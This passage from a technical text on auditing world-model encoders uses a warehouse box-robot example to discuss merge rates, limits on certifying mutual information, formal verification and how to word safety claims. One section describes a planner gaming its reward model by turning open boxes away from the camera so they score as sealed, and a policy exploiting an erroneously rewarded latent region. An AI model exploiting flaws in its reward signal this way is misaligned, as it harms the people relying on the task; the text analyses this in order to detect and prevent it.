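How urgently the designers should act depends on how much reward a mistake loses. With the rewards used earlier, a robot that shelves all 80 boxes unseen earns 0.90 per box instead of 0.98, a loss of 6.4 a day out of about 1,960. The designers might reasonably accept that loss until the next scheduled retraining. If an open box counts as −50 because it spills chemicals, shelving all 80 earns 72 − 400 = −328 a day, whereas resealing them all would earn 64. The designers should then restrict deployment immediately and retrain afterwards.

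### Distinctions nobody tested

The audit covers only lids, so the numbers above would be the same if the encoder had also merged soaked boxes with dry ones. To look for such losses, the auditor can search without a list, as described earlier, and separately ask what safety depends on. Wang and colleagues point out that two observation histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action. A list based only on the reward may therefore omit hazards that the designers would treat as constraints.

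These replies make an unlisted loss less likely, but they don't rule one out. No encoder that merges states can preserve enough for every reward the designers might think of later. Suppose it gives states s₁ and s₂ the same latent state, and they occur with probabilities p₁ and p₂. For the reward function that is 1 in s₁ and 0 everywhere else, the earlier formula for merged pairs gives an unavoidable error of at least p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂), which is positive. The argument applies even if the states differ only in the colour of the wall behind the shelf, because some reward function depends on that difference.

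Suppose an encoder maps 1,000 states to 999 latent states, merging two of them. It can represent a reward function exactly only if the function gives those two states the same reward. A function with values drawn at random from a continuous range has probability 0 of doing so. The encoder therefore cannot represent almost any reward function exactly, although the errors occur only at those two states.

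A similar argument applies to actions. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) considers two environments that look the same to a policy but need different actions. In one, action a₁ is better by at least δ, and in the other, a₂ is. If the policy chooses a₁ with probability q, it loses at least (1 − q)δ in the first environment and qδ in the second. These lower bounds add up to δ, so the policy loses at least δ/2 in one of the environments, and more data doesn't reduce that minimum.

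The box robot loses 0.2 by resealing a sealed box and 0.8 by placing an open one. When it can't tell them apart, the lowest loss it can guarantee for both is 0.16, by placing the box 20% of the time. Han and Feng note that safety suffers in the same way when the safe action differs between the two environments. They supply the missing information with a second encoder that infers from recent experience which environment the agent is in.

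*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds the loss over a whole episode. If an episode lasts H steps, treating merged states as one state costs at most a constant factor times

Hη_R + ½H²η_P

Here η_R measures how much the rewards of merged states differ, and η_P how much their transitions differ. With H = 10 and η_R = η_P = 0.01, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.5, so differences in where merged states lead can matter more than differences in their immediate rewards. If both terms are zero, the merges are harmless for the current reward function, but a new one can make η_R large even if the encoder stays the same.

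The best reply is that an encoder needs to preserve only the distinctions its designers might plausibly come to care about, not those that matter to every possible reward. The designers will never care about the wall, and an encoder that ignores it may learn faster and generalise better. A list, though incomplete, is at least an attempt to identify the distinctions they might care about.

### Changed conditions and changed readers

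The 3/n bound holds for the conditions in which staff sampled the pairs. If a new conveyor belt raises the share of boxes with their backs to the camera from 4% to 20%, the number of open boxes seen from behind rises from 8 to 40 a day. The encoder and its merge rate for each view stay the same.

Reporting a separate rate for each view handles such changes, because anyone can multiply each rate by the view's new share and add the products. This requires more data, since dividing 300 clean pairs equally among six views leaves each with 50 pairs and a limit of 6%.

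This doesn't help with kinds of box that the test didn't include, such as ones with transparent lids. For those, the best response is to keep checking after deployment. Missing eight open boxes among 2,000 is a rate of 0.4%, so a person needs to inspect about 750 randomly chosen shelved boxes for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 100 inspections a day, that takes eight days, during which the robot shelves about 60 open boxes. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable safeguard if an open box is only a nuisance, but a poor one if it could cause a chemical spill.

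The verdict also depends on the reward model that uses the representation. A reward model with a Lipschitz constant of 100 could separate the two photographs taken from behind, but it would magnify the world model's errors just as much. The robot's reward model can still get the rewards wrong for a pair that passes the distance test.

The auditor can fix this by running the robot's actual reward model on the matched pairs. A failure is any open box the model scores above 0.5 or any sealed box it scores below 0.5, and the auditor applies the zero-failure bound to those counts. The result covers the encoder and the reward model together. It does not cover a planner that ignores the reward model and aims at a goal picture, which needs its own test. It also no longer holds if the designers replace the reward model.

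### Limits on certifying mutual information

An auditor who wants to avoid lists altogether might try to measure how much information about the picture survives in the latent state. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that this can't produce a strong guarantee. They consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information, and that is right at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. Whatever the true information is, with probability at least 96% such a method returns no more than

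2 ln N + 5

in natural units, for N of at least 50. With 1,000 frames, this is 18.8 units, or about 27 bits. A million frames raise it only to 47 bits. Certifying 1,000 bits, roughly what a latent state of 32 numbers can hold, would take more than 10¹⁴⁹ frames. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) likewise concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information.

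The proof uses the same mathematics as the birthday problem. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 frames, all different. They may come from an unlimited variety of pictures or from a fixed set of 100 million. The fixed set would produce a repeat only about 0.5% of the time, so the auditor can't tell the two cases apart. But a set of 100 million pictures contains less than 27 bits of information. A method that is reliable for every distribution has to allow for the fixed set, so it can't report more than 27 bits even when the variety is unlimited.

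An auditor therefore cannot certify in this way, from samples alone, that an encoder has kept nearly everything in the picture, but can still make a claim about the lid. In a balanced test set, the lid carries exactly 1 bit because the auditor chose the proportions. If a probe's average logarithmic loss on new boxes is 0.15 bits, the latent state retains at least 0.85 bits about the lid, apart from sampling error. That is far below the 27-bit ceiling. The limit is therefore a good reason to test named distinctions.

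The theorem also covers only methods that assume nothing about the distribution. McAllester and Stratos suggest that estimates without a guarantee can still be useful, and propose using the difference between two estimated entropies. An auditor could use such an estimate to compare two encoders, but not as a bound in a safety claim.

### A planner that seeks out merged states

All the rates so far describe boxes as they happen to arrive, but a planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. If a merge gives a bad outcome a high predicted reward, the planner will tend to choose plans that lead to it. Wang and colleagues mention this tendency to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

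Suppose a planner compares 200 random plans, and each has a 1% chance of leading to a merged state that the reward model scores above every honest outcome. There is an 87% chance that at least one of the plans leads to such a state, in which case the planner will choose such a plan and fail.

The box robot could do worse by turning open boxes away from the camera. When an open box faces the camera, the reward model correctly predicts 0 for placing it on the shelf and 0.8 for resealing it first. But if the robot turns the box round, the latent state matches that of a sealed box, and the predicted reward for placing it is 1. If the time spent turning it reduces the score by 0.05, the plan scores 0.95 and beats resealing. The planner would then turn and shelve every open box, shelving 200 a day instead of the ten the audit allowed for, even though the encoder's merge rate for each view is unchanged.

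Agents that learn as they go can have the same problem without a planner. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) construct an example in *Deep SPI* where a starting state leads to s₂ with probability 1 − ε and otherwise to s₃. The encoder merges s₂ and s₃. This is harmless under the agent's original policy, which almost always takes action a₁, because the two states are then about equally valuable. The agent therefore has no reason to learn to separate them. But action a₂ earns 2 in s₂ and −2/ε in s₃. When the agent occasionally finds the reward of 2 through exploration, it switches to a₂ in both states. With ε = 0.01, it then gains 2 in 99% of episodes and loses 200 in the rest, an average of −0.02, even though a₂ is the best action in s₂.

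In another of their examples, a world model assigns a reward of 20 to a latent state in a region that the old policy almost never visited, where every real reward is negative. The error hardly affects the training loss because the data contain few visits to that region. A new policy optimised in the model goes straight to it.

Delgrange and colleagues address this problem by limiting how much each update can change the policy. The ratio of each action's new probability to its old one must lie between 2 − C and C, for a constant C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, the probability of an action that the agent takes 1% of the time can rise to only 1.2% after one update, and needs at least 22 updates to reach 50%. Meanwhile, the agent gathers experience of what the action does. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, with finite sets of states and actions and some further conditions, these updates never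 make the policy worse and eventually reach the optimum. On a benchmark of Atari games, agents trained with their method matched or exceeded strong baselines, so limiting the updates need not reduce performance much.

This protection is incomplete for the intended reward, because "worse" here means worse by the training reward. If that reward ignores lids, small steps lead to the wrong policy as surely as large ones. Limiting step size is useful mainly because it gives the auditor time to test again between updates.

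The auditor can respond most directly by including the planner in the audit. The planner runs in a simulator that computes the intended reward from the simulator's own variables, and the auditor compares the predicted and true rewards of the plans it selects. If 300 independently selected plans contain no serious overestimate, the 1% limit applies to that planner's choices, which are what the designers care about. The limit no longer applies if the planner gets more time to search, gains a new action such as turning boxes, or starts from an updated policy.

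The designers can also remove the incentive to exploit a merge, but only once the auditor knows about it. If the reward model scores every box seen from behind as 0, the planner no longer gains by turning open boxes away from the camera, and instead gains by turning sealed ones towards it.

### Where proof is possible

Sampling can't lower the merge rate's upper limit to zero, but in some systems the auditor doesn't need to sample. The simplest case is an environment small enough to enumerate. A fixed maze with 100 squares, one agent and one piece of cheese has 9,900 states. The auditor can encode all of them and compare all 49 million pairs. If no two encodings are too close together, the encoder has merged no states in that maze.

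With a few continuous variables, a fine grid can replace the full list. Suppose the auditor knows that turning the flap by one degree never moves the latent state by more than 0.02, and checks the angle every two degrees. Any real angle is then within one degree of a checked one, so its latent state is within 0.02 of a checked state. If both members of a pair can differ by that much, grid pairs must be at least 0.29 apart to guarantee that all pairs between the grid points are at least 0.25 apart. The number of scenes to render and encode rises steeply with the number of variables, and five variables with 50 values each already make 312.5 million.

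*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) instead uses a latent space whose states can all be listed. The encoder outputs a string of bits, which gives 512 to 16,384 possible latent states in the experiments. A standard algorithm can then compute the exact probability of failure in the latent model. The tasks were simple control problems with two to eight state variables, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

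To carry a result over to the real environment, they bound the difference in behaviour between two states that share a latent state. The bound is

(L_R + γL_P)/(1 − γ) × (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂))

where L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and transitions, and ξ(s) is how often the agent visits state s. The rarer the states, the weaker the bound, and for an open box that never appeared in the data, it is infinite. It is also loose for ordinary states. With the error limits they report and γ = 0.99, the first factor lies between 15 and 68 in their five environments. Two probabilities of failure can't differ by more than 1, so at this discount factor the bound excludes nothing, although the policies that ran on these latent states performed about as well as the originals.

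For neural networks, a solver can sometimes prove that no two inputs are merged. In *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023), Cui, Bertalan and colleagues search a region of inputs for the pair with the same output that are furthest apart. If the greatest distance is zero, the network is injective on that region. Otherwise, the solver returns a pair of inputs that the network merges. The method works for networks built from ReLU units, because a yes-or-no variable can represent whether each unit is active. The solver's answer is a proof because it covers every combination of these variables, ruling out many at once.

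A second theorem in the same paper fits audits even better. It tests whether one function's output determines another's, by maximising

‖f₂(x) − f₂(y)‖ subject to f₁(x) = f₁(y)

Cui and colleagues use it to compare a network with a pruned copy of itself. If f₁ is the encoder and f₂ the intended reward, the maximum is the largest difference in reward between any two inputs that the encoder merges. A maximum of zero proves that, within the region, the encoder has kept all the information needed to compute the reward. The designers would have to write the intended reward as a formula that the solver can handle, which is hard for pictures and easier for a simulator's variables.

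Size is the main obstacle. The networks in these experiments had two or three inputs at most and a few dozen units, and Cui and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. Their basic formulation needs two yes-or-no variables for every input and every unit, so a picture of 49,152 numbers would need more than 98,000 of these variables for the inputs alone.

Injectivity alone is also too weak, because two latent states can differ by less than any useful reader can detect, as the language-model results illustrate. The encoder needs a margin, a positive constant L′ such that the distance between two latent states is always at least L′ times the distance between their inputs. If L′ is 0.1 and opening the flap changes the picture by at least 3.5, the latent states are at least 0.35 apart, which is above the threshold of 0.25. A continuous encoder that compresses 49,152 numbers into 32 can have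 such a margin for a family of scenes that only a few variables describe, but not for all possible pictures.

The most practical way to guarantee that a representation keeps listed features is to have them bypass the encoder. In Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez's design, each state has labels, such as "goal" or "unsafe", and the latent state reserves one bit for each. The encoder produces only the remaining bits, so two states with different labels can never share a latent state, however poorly the encoder is trained.

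For the box robot, the designers could add a bit for the lid. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of whatever sets the bit. A simulator has a variable with the right value, but the warehouse would need a sensor or an image classifier. A classifier that misses 2% of open lids would miss four a day, twice the bench pairs' limit. The world model also has to predict the bit correctly for future states, and the reward model has to use it. Even so, designers can test a lid classifier more easily than a whole encoder, and replace it without retraining everything else. Like the other methods, this one does not protect a feature that is missing from the list.

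None of this is routine yet for robots that work from camera images. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents world models with measurable abstraction error and formal checks as a research direction, and cites early results as evidence that it is feasible.

### Wording the claim

Most deployed encoders will therefore come with a statistical claim, and its wording should include the conditions on which it depends. "The encoder preserves the lid" leaves them all out. A claim with the following form doesn't:

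*For this distinction, in states sampled from this distribution, this reader fails in at most this share of cases, with this level of confidence.*

The auditor then adds the failures already known and the conditions nobody tested. For the box robot, the entries would be as follows.

| Part of the claim | Entry for the box robot |
|---|---|
| Distinction | Sealed lid or flap raised by at least two centimetres |
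| Distribution | Boxes seen from the front or side, under the warehouse's present lighting |
| Reader | Any reward model with a Lipschitz constant of at most 4 |
| Error | The encoder merges at most 1% of matched pairs, with 95% confidence (none in 300) |
| Average performance | Probe error of 0.016 on 960 frames, half of them open, against 0.25 for guessing |
| Known failure | At least one open lid seen from behind; assume all, about 8 a day |
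| Not tested | Wet cardboard, transparent lids, scenes that the planner selects |

The error entry is about merges because the 300 pairs measured merges. If the auditor later runs the actual reward model on the same pairs, the model's failure rate can replace that entry, with that particular network as the reader.

The claim should also state the encoder version and test date. It lapses when the designers retrain the encoder, move the camera or let the planner rotate boxes. Boxes from a new supplier may need only a fresh sample of pairs, since the encoder and its known failures stay the same.
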